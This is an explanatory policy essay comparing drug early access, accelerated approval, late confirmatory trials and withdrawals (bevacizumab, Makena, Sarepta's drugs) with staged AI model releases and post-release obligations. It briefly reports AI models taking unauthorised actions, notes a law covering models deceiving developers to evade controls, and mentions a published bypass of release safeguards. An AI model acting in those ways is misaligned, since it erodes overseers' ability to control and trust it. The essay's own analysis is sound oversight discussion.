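A regulator can also ease the pressure for quick approval by letting some people have the product while testing continues. Under expanded access, a patient with a serious illness can receive an unapproved drug if no comparable treatment exists and the patient cannot join a trial. The company must agree to supply the drug, and the FDA must give permission, which it nearly always does. Doctors report serious side effects, but there is usually no comparison group, so the programme cannot show whether the drug works. Wider sale still requires approval, which is usually based on the trials.

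AIDS activists won a broader version called the parallel track, which the government proposed in 1990 and adopted in 1992. It gave promising drugs to people with HIV who could not join a trial, for instance because they were too ill or lived too far away. Controlled trials were to continue alongside it, and officials could halt the parallel track if it interfered with the trials. Patients received the HIV drug stavudine under this scheme. Its manufacturer randomly assigned them to one of two doses, so early access also helped to show how side effects varied with dose.

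The Right to Try Act of 2018 put less emphasis on learning from patients' use of a drug. It covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have tried the approved treatments and cannot join a trial. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial, which mainly tests for safety, and must still be in development. The patient doesn't need the FDA's permission. Companies send the agency only a brief annual summary, and the law restricts how the FDA can use patients' results when it reviews the drug.

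Few companies have supplied drugs under the Act, which is unsurprising because the FDA was already allowing nearly every request for expanded access. When patients could not get a drug, it was usually because the company would not or could not supply it, and the Act does not require companies to do so. Supporters had identified a real need, but Congress mostly removed an FDA check that had seldom kept patients from getting drugs.

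### Four staged releases of AI models

AI developers have used early access both to limit danger and to learn how people use a model. Four releases differed greatly in how much they restricted access and in the conditions for expanding it.

| Release | Who got in first | What the developer could learn | What led to wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Everyone, but only to a small version; some researchers got larger ones | Whether people believed its text and whether software could detect it | Nine months without strong evidence of misuse |
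| ChatGPT (2022) | Anyone who signed up | How the public used it and where it failed | No separate decision, since access was already open |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Selected organisations | Which software flaws it could find | Safeguards that Anthropic considered good enough for a related public model |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Selected partners | How it performed for those partners | Clearance by the administration |

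GPT-2 was a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published a small version in February 2019 and larger ones in May, August and November. University researchers studied the larger versions in the meantime. The staged release resembled a series of drug trials more closely than most later AI releases have, because OpenAI had time to collect evidence between stages. But other groups were building similar models, which reduced the benefit of holding GPT-2 back. OpenAI also could not see what people did with copies on their own computers, so the absence of known misuse was weak evidence of safety.

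OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" when it launched the service in November 2022. The name reflected the company's hope for feedback but set no limit on who could join. About a million people signed up within five days. Two months after launch, OpenAI began selling a subscription without first announcing that the research had reached a particular result, so early access became general release by default.

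Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because hackers could have used it to attack critical infrastructure. The company gave access to selected organisations that could look for and repair flaws in important software.

In the next stage, in June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards, and kept the unprotected version from the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people can easily get round the safeguards, the public gains abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Within days of the release, someone published a way round them, which led to the export controls.

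A preview among trusted partners could not have tested those safeguards properly. A developer chooses partners who are unlikely to misuse the model, so a preview without incidents is little evidence of what criminals will do. Before widening access, the developer needs skilled people to try to misuse the model. Drug trials have a similar limit when they leave out patients who are likely to have complications.

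The government influenced both the limited preview and the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Officials had not yet finished their own testing framework, so outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision. A limited preview can reduce harm while it lasts, but without a stated condition for ending it, outsiders cannot tell whether good evidence or impatience led to wider access.

### When early access undermines the study

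Early access to a drug can make its trial harder to complete. A volunteer in a controlled trial may get a placebo or an older drug. People who are sure they can get the new drug elsewhere have much less reason to volunteer.

Suppose a trial needs 600 patients and 1,000 suitable patients fall ill each month. If 10% of them volunteer, the trial fills in six months. If expanded access opens and the share drops to 2%, filling the trial takes 30 months. Everyone who falls ill in the additional two years has to choose a treatment without the trial's result.

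The New York Times reported in November 1989 that some researchers feared expanded access to didanosine was drawing people away from the trials. The programme eventually supplied the drug to about 25 times as many people as took part in the main follow-up trial, but that trial still finished. Early access did not prevent a good study, partly because expanded access and the trial were meant for different patients.

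Blood plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19 is a more troubling example. In the spring of 2020 the United States began offering it to hospital patients through an expanded access programme with no untreated comparison group. By August, when the FDA authorised emergency use, more than 70,000 people had received it, and doctors still did not know whether it saved lives. Doctors got an answer from Britain's much smaller RECOVERY trial, which randomly assigned more than 11,000 patients to plasma or ordinary care. In each group, 24% died within 28 days.

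Officials can reduce this problem by reserving early access for people who cannot join the trial. If a drug is scarce, they can also allocate it by lottery and compare those who receive it with those who do not. The stavudine programme made a more limited comparison, between two doses. AIDS activists asked for a similar separation between early access and testing when they supported expanded access to saquinavir but insisted on a large trial.

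AI developers don't need volunteers in the same way, because they can randomly give a new version to some users and leave the rest on the old one. They lose that comparison once everybody has the new version. They may also find it impractical to go back, because business customers build products on a preview and users come to rely on it. Each new group given access makes it harder to end the preview if later tests go badly.

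One safeguard is to write down in advance what must happen before the next group gets access. Anthropic set a similar condition for its own staff in 2026. After its models took unauthorised actions, it moved product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its former job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For a preview, a developer could, for example, wait to admit the next group until outside testers have spent a fixed amount of effort trying and failing to defeat the safeguards, even if the planned launch date passes.

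### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had held back both a future model and some finished ones. The company had moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that this delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

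Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. Some launches were delayed, but Amodei did not give the length of this pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) combines the two decisions into a six-week delay to a release, but the passage it quotes mentions no such period for the launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

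The pause in launches is the more direct evidence about pre-release checks. Anthropic had models it could have sold, but it waited because it found that a safeguard was below its own standard. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei also called the six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. More than 100 further employees, including senior people who had led work on capabilities, were moving to safety and security. Evidently, a developer can slow down despite commercial pressure.

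But the pressure may have been weaker than this, or may even have favoured the announcement. Anthropic had joined the stock market only eleven days earlier, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's share price is not enough to tell whether investors welcomed the caution or were reacting to rumours that weekend, reported in Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

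The company also had a reputation to defend. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices help the company recruit staff and sometimes win over customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. If he is right, a delay can bring commercial benefits as well as costs. That would be good for safety, but the November decisions would then not be a pure test of whether Anthropic would sacrifice money for safety.

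Anthropic held firm on one safety check and relaxed another within a few months that year. It had earlier weakened a safety pledge to keep pace with competitors, according to The Next Web. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. The article also reported that OpenAI was introducing new safety practices at the time because its coming Astra model posed potentially critical cyber risks.

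Competition probably also limits how far Anthropic will go alone. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying only 14 days, although it calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. This pause would give evaluators time with a model before it helps build its successor, which partly addresses Hobbhahn's objection that tests before a public launch come too late.

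This reveals little about user demand, because customers could still use Anthropic's existing models and the reports of the delay mention no campaign to release the new ones. Demand would test Anthropic's rule more seriously if a rival released a clearly better model and customers began to leave while Anthropic's classifiers were still below standard. The company would then have to choose between its rule and its revenue, and no outside body could make it keep the rule.

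## Getting the follow-up study done

The case for early release usually depends on a promise to find out later whether the product works. Drug companies make that promise to the FDA when they receive accelerated approval, and researchers have now tracked many approvals long enough to see how often the follow-up studies showed whether the drug worked.

### What became of 46 early approvals

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, used public records to trace cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. The FDA approves a drug separately for each use, and these approvals covered 129 uses of 59 drugs, according to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research. The main analysis covered the 46 uses approved by the end of 2017,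 because their makers had had more than five years to finish a confirmatory trial. A drug counted as beneficial if its trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

Only 20 of the 46 (43%) met that standard, yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. Another 10 (22%) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15%) still had no result after a median of 6.3 years. Nine of the converted approvals had shown neither benefit (McIntyre, 2024, *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*).

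| Result of the confirmatory trial | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| No result yet | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 10 | 7 | 46 |

The FDA could convert those nine because it does not insist on longer survival or better quality of life. It often accepts progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the cancer grows. Liu and his colleagues found that the FDA based 19 of the 48 conversions among the 129 uses on survival and 21 on progression-free survival. It based another seven, all between 2021 and 2023, on tumour shrinkage, sometimes together with how long the shrinkage lasted. It converted the remaining one despite a negative trial.

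McIntyre describes one of these drugs, capmatinib, which treats a type of lung cancer. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2020 because tumours shrank, and converted that to full approval two years later based on the same measurements from the same trial. The trial had grown from 97 to 160 patients but still had no comparison group. The company had met its obligation, but doctors still did not know whether capmatinib helped people live longer than other treatments did.

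A confirmatory trial may also test a different use from the one first approved. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval did not match the original one, most often because it covered patients at an earlier stage of treatment. This can bring a good drug to more people. But if the trial fails, doctors cannot easily tell whether the drug works for the sicker patients who got it first.

Conversion to regular approval matters because the FDA has little leverage over the company afterwards. Cliff said in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug. Liu told RAPS, a trade publication for regulatory specialists, that a company has little reason to pay for a trial that might produce unfavorable results.

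### Could the unconfirmed drugs still work?

Some of them probably do. Steve Usdin, an editor at the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury, attacked the study in *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, arguing that a missing survival result is not evidence that a drug fails and that the FDA had never made a survival benefit a condition of conversion to regular approval. Imatinib, the leukaemia drug, won regular approval based on progression-free survival. Patients with the same leukaemia already live so long that a trial large and long enough to show that a newer drug prolongs life would be close to impossible.

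Usdin's other main example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Survival after diagnosis has risen from about two years to ten, and most of the drugs responsible received accelerated approval. By his account, none of them has shown a survival benefit in a trial.

McIntyre accepts the point about leukaemia but explains it differently. Researchers had already shown that the measurements used for those drugs predict survival, so the FDA could properly rely on them for regular approval. The evidence is weaker for myeloma, where changes in progression-free survival accounted for only 43% of the variation in survival across trials. In one myeloma trial, BELLINI, a company that looked only at progression-free survival would have reported a success, because the new treatment cut the rate of cancer growth or death by 42%. But the death rate was about 19% higher than with placebo.

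Evidence from ordinary treatment supports Usdin to some extent. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that patients with solid tumours did better on most of the accelerated-approval drugs it studied than on existing treatments. But the drug company Genentech employed researchers on the study, and because doctors do not assign treatments at random in ordinary practice, patients who get a new drug may be fitter or be treated at better hospitals.

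The 43% is therefore the share of early approvals with a demonstrated benefit. The other 57% are not necessarily useless, since seven trials had not reported and some others may have missed a real effect. The 43% could also overstate how much the drugs help, because a statistically clear gain may be too small for patients to notice. Naci and colleagues studied a partly overlapping set of 90 cancer approvals and found evidence of longer survival for 27, no such evidence for 30 and no answer either way for 33. For patients choosing a treatment, follow-up failed most in those 33 cases.

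### How many trials are late

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services audits the department's agencies, including the FDA. The inspector general's 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covered all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre had granted between 1992 and 2021. Companies had not finished the required trials for 104 of them, and for 35 of those at least one trial had passed its original completion date. Those 35 were a third of the approvals with unfinished trials and about one in eight of all accelerated approvals, though news reports often described them as a third of the total.

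The late trials were about 20 months overdue on average, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag* (2022). Four were more than five years late. The longest delay, nearly twelve years, was in the trial of mafenide acetate, a burn treatment the FDA approved in 1998. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of that money may have paid for effective treatment, but nobody knew how much.

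HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 approvals and raised concerns about how the FDA had reached its decision in three of them. The follow-up went badly in all three. The maker of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab ended its confirmatory trial when it stopped selling the drug. The trial of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed. Eteplirsen, for a muscle disease, had been on sale for eight years without confirmation, and its trial, due in 2021, was still unfinished. Auditors had picked ten of the 24 approvals because people had already complained about them, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often this happens. But the three cases suggest that the approvals with the weakest evidence, which most need a prompt follow-up, may be the least likely to get one.

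### Why trials stall once a drug is on sale

Recruiting for a trial is even harder after approval than during early access, because any suitable patient can then get the drug from a doctor. User demand hinders recruitment here, though no one has petitioned for weaker evidence. Usdin adds that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug, as they did in the imatinib trial. Companies can avoid part of the problem by testing the drug for a related use for which it is not yet on sale, but this leaves the original question open.

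The company's incentives matter just as much. Suppose a drug earns its maker $300 million a year, and the maker thinks the trial has a 40% chance of failing, which would end sales. Delaying the result by a year brings in another $300 million if the trial is going to fail, and makes no difference to sales if it is going to succeed. The delay is therefore worth 0.4 × $300 million, or $120 million, on average.

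The calculation can change if a successful study would open up a wider use for the drug. If that use would earn $200 million a year, a year's delay also loses an expected 0.6 × $200 million, or $120 million, which cancels the gain from waiting. If the chance of failure is 20%, delay gains $60 million and loses $160 million. So a company has good reason to hurry if it believes in its drug, but does better to take its time if it has doubts.

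The record fits this pattern. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval by August 2024. The median time to conversion was 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not. Drugs that carried the most serious safety warning at approval took 4.6 years, against 2.9 for the rest. Incentives could explain these differences, but a large benefit also shows up sooner in a trial and makes the decision easier for officials. Either way, Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat a long delay as a warning sign.

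Sometimes nobody has much reason to finish the follow-up study. In 1996, the FDA approved midodrine for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand. By 2022, its follow-up trial was seven years overdue. *OIG: One-third of Accelerated Approvals have Delayed Confirmatory Trials* (Myshko, 2022) reported that the original maker had stopped selling the drug while other companies sold cheap copies. The inspector general's staff thought this might have weakened the maker's incentive to complete the trial.

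Enforcement did little to offset these incentives. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied the timing of confirmatory trials, wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", according to the medical news site HCPLive. In response to the 2022 audit, the FDA's drug centre said seriously ill patients had repeatedly told it they would accept some uncertainty about a new drug's benefit. That is a fair defence of approving the drug early, but it does not explain why the uncertainty should last longer than the company had agreed.

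### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), signed on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending law. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or to start within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The agency also has a faster procedure for withdrawing an approval, and an internal council meant to keep its decisions consistent.

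The rule about starting early has the best evidence behind it. Of the 102 trials Tibau and colleagues examined, 81 were already running at approval, and the FDA converted those approvals after a median of 2.8 years. For the 21 that started later, the median was 5.6 years. An early start also deals with the recruitment problem, since patients can enrol before they have another way to get the drug. But the comparison probably exaggerates the rule's effect. Companies that started early may have had better drugs or more money, and the study did not adjust for this. It also left out unresolved approvals.

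In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it would generally consider a trial "under way" only if patients had started enrolling, the completion date was realistic, and the company's plans made timely completion likely, so registering a trial would generally not be enough. Congress let the agency decide whether and when to require a trial to be under way.

It is too early to say how well the law works. Tibau and colleagues studied only approvals from 2022 or earlier. If conversion still takes about three years, evidence from even the drugs approved in 2023 would only have started to become available in 2026. The council made a modest start, with two meetings in 2023 and a one-page annual report. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council. The FDA disagreed and had not done so when the inspector general's office closed the recommendation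 in May 2026.

A larger limit is that the duty applies only to accelerated approvals. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026) reports on a study by Shkabari and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA, of 385 cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. A company with a regular approval does not have to run a confirmatory trial for the FDA, however uncertain the surrogate is. Some of those surrogates will have been reliable enough to make another trial unnecessary, but the deadline and the faster withdrawal procedure don't apply even where they were not.

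This weakens any judgement that looks at accelerated approval in isolation. The pathway's failures are visible because the law requires someone to look for them. If officials allowed it, stricter rules for accelerated approval could push companies to seek regular approval on similar evidence. The number of overdue trials would then fall without patients learning anything more about the drugs.

### ESSENCE, a trial that took nine years

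Sarepta Therapeutics sells drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which boys gradually lose the ability to walk because their muscles lack the protein dystrophin. The FDA gave accelerated approval to two of them, Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021, because they raised dystrophin levels. Each drug is for boys with particular mutations. A single confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, was meant to test whether the extra dystrophin helped patients.

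The trial enrolled 225 boys and compared the drugs with a placebo over 96 weeks. Its primary endpoint, the measure researchers had chosen in advance to judge the drugs, was how fast the boys could climb four steps. Sarepta announced in November 2025 that the trial had missed that endpoint. The p-value was 0.309, which means if the drugs did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 31% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

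Sarepta blamed the COVID-19 pandemic. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said that boys had missed an unusual number of doses and that being shut in had affected their fitness (BioPharma Dive, 2025). He also thought the wide range of ages had distorted the result. The company later ran an analysis that left out patients affected by the pandemic, and pointed to favourable trends and to studies of boys treated outside the trial.

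The pandemic did disrupt the study, and missing the endpoint does not prove that the drugs are useless. But an analysis chosen after the results are known is much weaker evidence than the planned one. Leaving out boys who missed doses can make the two groups less alike, because those boys may have differed from the others in ways that affect their strength. There are also many reasonable ways to divide up the patients. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective in one analysis, it has about a 23% chance in at least one of five independent analyses (1 − 0.95⁵).

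Ingram also said that when the FDA approved Vyondys, it told Sarepta it would seek withdrawal only if "no relevant analysis would confirm a clinical benefit". This is the company's account. If it is accurate, the agency agreed before the trial ended to a test that a useless drug could easily pass, because one favourable analysis among many would be enough.

In March 2026 Sarepta said that, after hearing from the FDA, it would apply to convert both accelerated approvals to traditional ones. The agency accepted the applications for review in June and is due to decide by 28 February 2027, according to PPMD's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026). Both drugs stay on sale in the meantime, and by that date Vyondys will have been on the market for more than seven years.

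FDORA's main new condition would not have prevented this, because the trial was under way well before either approval. It took nine years and ended in 2025, so it must have begun around 2016. Progress reports every six months might have exposed the delays sooner, but they would have helped only if someone had been prepared to act on them.

Families do not seem to have been the main obstacle either. Boys took part in a placebo-controlled trial even though the drugs went on sale while it was running. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD), a patient group, thanked those families, praised the FDA for its "regulatory adaptability" and asked it to review the drugs rigorously. In *Sarepta Announces Plans to Submit sNDAs for AMONDYS 45 and VYONDYS 53* (2026), PPMD had earlier welcomed the company's plan to submit more data. The group clearly wants access to continue, but the long wait for an answer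 came from the trial's slow progress and from an agreement that set no firm consequence for a bad result.

### What AI developers have to do after release

After releasing a model, AI developers already monitor how people use it, investigate incidents and sometimes revise their safety reports. Little of this resembles a confirmatory trial, and the law mostly requires developers to report events rather than answer questions left open at release.

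California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers injuries from stolen model weights (the files that make up a model) or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Large developers must send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

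The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep assessing risks and to report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how they can comply. Developers who sign it agree to send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They also agree to monitor models after release, give outside evaluators access and, with some exceptions, update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. Developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, and fines for violations can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

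Incident reports, like reports of drug side effects, can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. But they depend on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the model, and they don't show how often the harm occurs. Ten reports might represent ten cases or ten thousand. If no reports arrive, the safeguards may be working or the developer may be missing the failures. The European code's six-monthly update comes closest to a follow-up study because it requires the developer to revisit its earlier conclusions on a fixed date, but the developer still largely chooses which evidence would change them.

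### A follow-up obligation for one release

A developer could commit itself to more than this before a release. Suppose it wants to sell a model that can write and run code, and outside testers have had only five days to try to defeat the safeguards against hacking. They found no way through, but five days is too short to settle the matter. The developer opens the model to a first group of customers, who run about 100,000 sessions a day, on these terms:

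| Term | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Do the safeguards stop customers from using the model to break into computers they have no right to enter? |
| Population | Every session in which the model can run code, including sessions through other companies' products. Reviewers draw 30,000 at random from the first 60 days, with customers' names removed. |
| Outcome | A session fails if the model completes a working step of an unauthorised break-in. Two outside reviewers decide, without knowing whether the developer's filters flagged it. |
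| Second test | Outside specialists spend 500 hours trying to defeat the safeguards. |
| Pass mark | No failed session in the sample, and no method of attack that works repeatedly. |
| Deadline | The developer publishes the result 90 days after release, leaving out details that would help attackers. |
| Bad result | The developer switches off code execution within 24 hours. It may restore it after a repaired version passes both tests. |
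| Late result | The developer admits no new customers from day 91 and switches off code execution on day 120. |

If reviewers find no failures in 30,000 sessions, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000. At 100,000 sessions a day, that still allows up to ten failures daily. Random sampling cannot rule out a rare but serious misuse, so the specialists have to look for one deliberately.

A strict pass mark will also stop some fairly safe models. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one failure. A failed test should therefore lead to a repair and a new test, not a permanent ban. The developer could choose a more lenient mark, but it would have to do so before release and explain how many break-ins it was willing to risk.

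Several of the terms guard against problems that arose with drugs. The study question concerns the harm itself. For eteplirsen, BioPharma Dive reported, the FDA asked only whether higher doses worked better. The developer must also list before release any sessions it will exclude, so that it cannot find reasons later to drop unfavorable ones. The main result decides the outcome, even if another analysis looks better. Because models change more often than drugs, an update must not restart the 90 days. Reviewers should report results for each version, and a version that appears near the deadline needs its own sample before an earlier version's pass can apply to it.

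The rule for late results matters most, because it reverses the incentive that slows drug trials. A drug company that doubts its product keeps earning money from it while the trial is unfinished. Under these terms, a developer stops gaining customers as soon as it misses the deadline, and a month later it loses the feature its existing customers are paying for, so it has a reason to finish on time even if it expects bad results.

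No current law requires a developer to accept such terms. A large developer could make them partly binding in California by writing them into its published safety framework, since SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. But a $1 million penalty is a small price for keeping a successful product on sale. The developer could also amend the framework, even on day 89, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

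## Withdrawing a product that people want to keep

A follow-up study, even one that finishes on time, protects people only if someone acts on a bad result. By then people are using the product, and many want to keep it. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, quotes a senior FDA official who thought withdrawing a drug was in some ways a bigger problem than getting the study done. The official said that a drug gains "a huge and vocal constituency" while it is on sale, and that removing it becomes "a political nightmare".

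Early release creates part of this demand. Most patients who ask for a drug before approval have never taken it, but after approval some of them take it and come to believe it is keeping them alive.

### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. The FDA approved it for bowel cancer in 2004. In February 2008 the agency gave it accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer, although the FDA's advisory committee had voted five to four against. The approval rested on one trial, E2100. Adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy lengthened the median time before the cancer grew by 5.5 months, but it did not clearly help the women live longer.

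The FDA relied on two more trials that were already running, AVADO and RIBBON-1, to confirm the result. Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) report the trials' findings in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*. In the last column, 1.00 means that women died at the same rate with bevacizumab as without it.

| Trial | Chemotherapy | Women | Extra months before the cancer grew | Relative death rate (95% confidence interval) |
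|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) |
| RIBBON-1 | A taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 | 0.88 (0.69–1.13) |

Bevacizumab slowed the cancer in every comparison, but by much less in the new ones than in E2100. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, offered a likely reason in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010). Researchers had stopped E2100 early, after 65% of the planned events, because the results looked good, and a trial stopped at such a point may have caught what he called a "random high".

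Across the three trials, bevacizumab also raised the share of women who had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, from 23% on chemotherapy alone to 37%. About 17,000 American women with breast cancer were taking the drug in late 2010. If they fared like the women in the trials, roughly 2,400 more of them had such a side effect than would have without it. The evidence on deaths is less clear. Pazdur attributed the deaths of 0.8% to 1.2% of patients to bevacizumab, while Vitry and colleagues report that treatment killed about 1.8% of patients with or without the drug.

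In July 2010 the committee voted twelve to one to remove the breast cancer approval. The FDA proposed the removal in December, and Genentech asked for a hearing. Analysts estimated that the company stood to lose nearly $1 billion in sales.

### What the patients' testimony could show

At the two-day hearing in June 2011, thirty-five members of the public spoke. The FDA also received about 450 written submissions, mostly from people who wanted to keep the approval because they thought bevacizumab had helped them or someone close to them. Some women with advanced cancer credited the drug with their survival and called themselves "super-responders". Most patient groups took their side, but the National Breast Cancer Coalition did not. Its vice president, Christine Brunswick, a survivor herself, said the decision "can't be driven by anecdotes".

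Hardly anyone mentioned side effects except to call them manageable. A speaker from SHARE, a survivors' group, described one member who had bled severely and another who had had a brain haemorrhage, and said that "those people don't come to testify."

Suppose 1,000 women take a drug that has no effect on survival, and 100 of them would have lived unusually long on chemotherapy alone. All 100 can truthfully tell a hearing that they took the drug and outlived their prognosis. Their testimony would not help an official judge whether the drug works, because they would have lived just as long without it. Pazdur accepted that some women might benefit from bevacizumab. But nobody had shown that such a group existed or how to identify its members in advance, as doctors later could with gefitinib.

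The committee voted six to none for withdrawal, and one woman accused it of "killing 17,000 women with one vote". On 18 November 2011 the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval and addressed part of her 69-page decision directly to patients.

Many women could still get the drug. It stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could prescribe it for breast cancer, and Medicare kept paying for it, at about $88,000 a year, according to California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer*. A guideline committee whose advice insurers follow voted 24 to 0, with one abstention, to keep recommending it. Vitry and colleagues note that nine of the 27 members of the breast cancer guideline panel had received money from Genentech, though they could not tell whether this mattered.

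Other doctors had already changed their minds. In 122 American cancer practices, use of bevacizumab for breast cancer fell by 63% between May 2010 and just before the formal withdrawal, and no change in guidelines or insurance explained the drop. The public campaign therefore did not accurately reflect what doctors and their patients were choosing by then.

### Makena and the offer of another trial

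Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had one baby too early. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 because, in a trial, fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks. The FDA expected their babies to be healthier too, but the trial was not designed to test this.

The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the trial behind the approval. Its results came in 2019. Women who took Makena had no fewer early births, and their babies were no healthier. These results were worse for Makena than the confirmatory trials had been for bevacizumab, because they did not reproduce even the finding that had led to approval.

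The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the hearing followed in October 2022. Celia Witten, who presided, summarized it in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023). The advisory committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, and the manufacturer, Covis, accepted this. The committee then voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena worked, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another trial.

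Covis and its supporters said the trial had studied the wrong women. Most of them lived outside the United States and were at lower risk of preterm birth, which in America is especially common among Black women. The Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance argued that results from women of colour in the United States should count for more than those from white women in Europe. But FDA reviewers found that Makena's apparent effect in the first trial was no larger in Black women than in others, and the second trial showed no benefit in any subgroup chosen in advance. Elise Erickson, a midwife and researcher, told the hearing that Black women, whom doctors had long experimented on without consent, deserved better data before anyone assumed the hormone suited them.

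Covis then offered to limit Makena to a higher-risk group and run a new trial while the drug stayed on sale. The group came from an analysis of 87 of the 1,708 women, which Covis had done after seeing the results. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating". The new trial would again have counted early births, so even a success would not have confirmed that babies benefited, as Witten pointed out.

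Covis also claimed that recruiting women for the next study would be easier if Makena remained on the market. The patient representative on the committee disagreed, saying that if the drug were on sale, "I would find a way to get it" instead of risking a placebo. Another member, however, worried that women would not volunteer to take a drug the FDA had just withdrawn. Witten thought recruitment would be harder with Makena on sale, but she also thought the FDA should base its decision on benefits and risks, not on what would suit the study.

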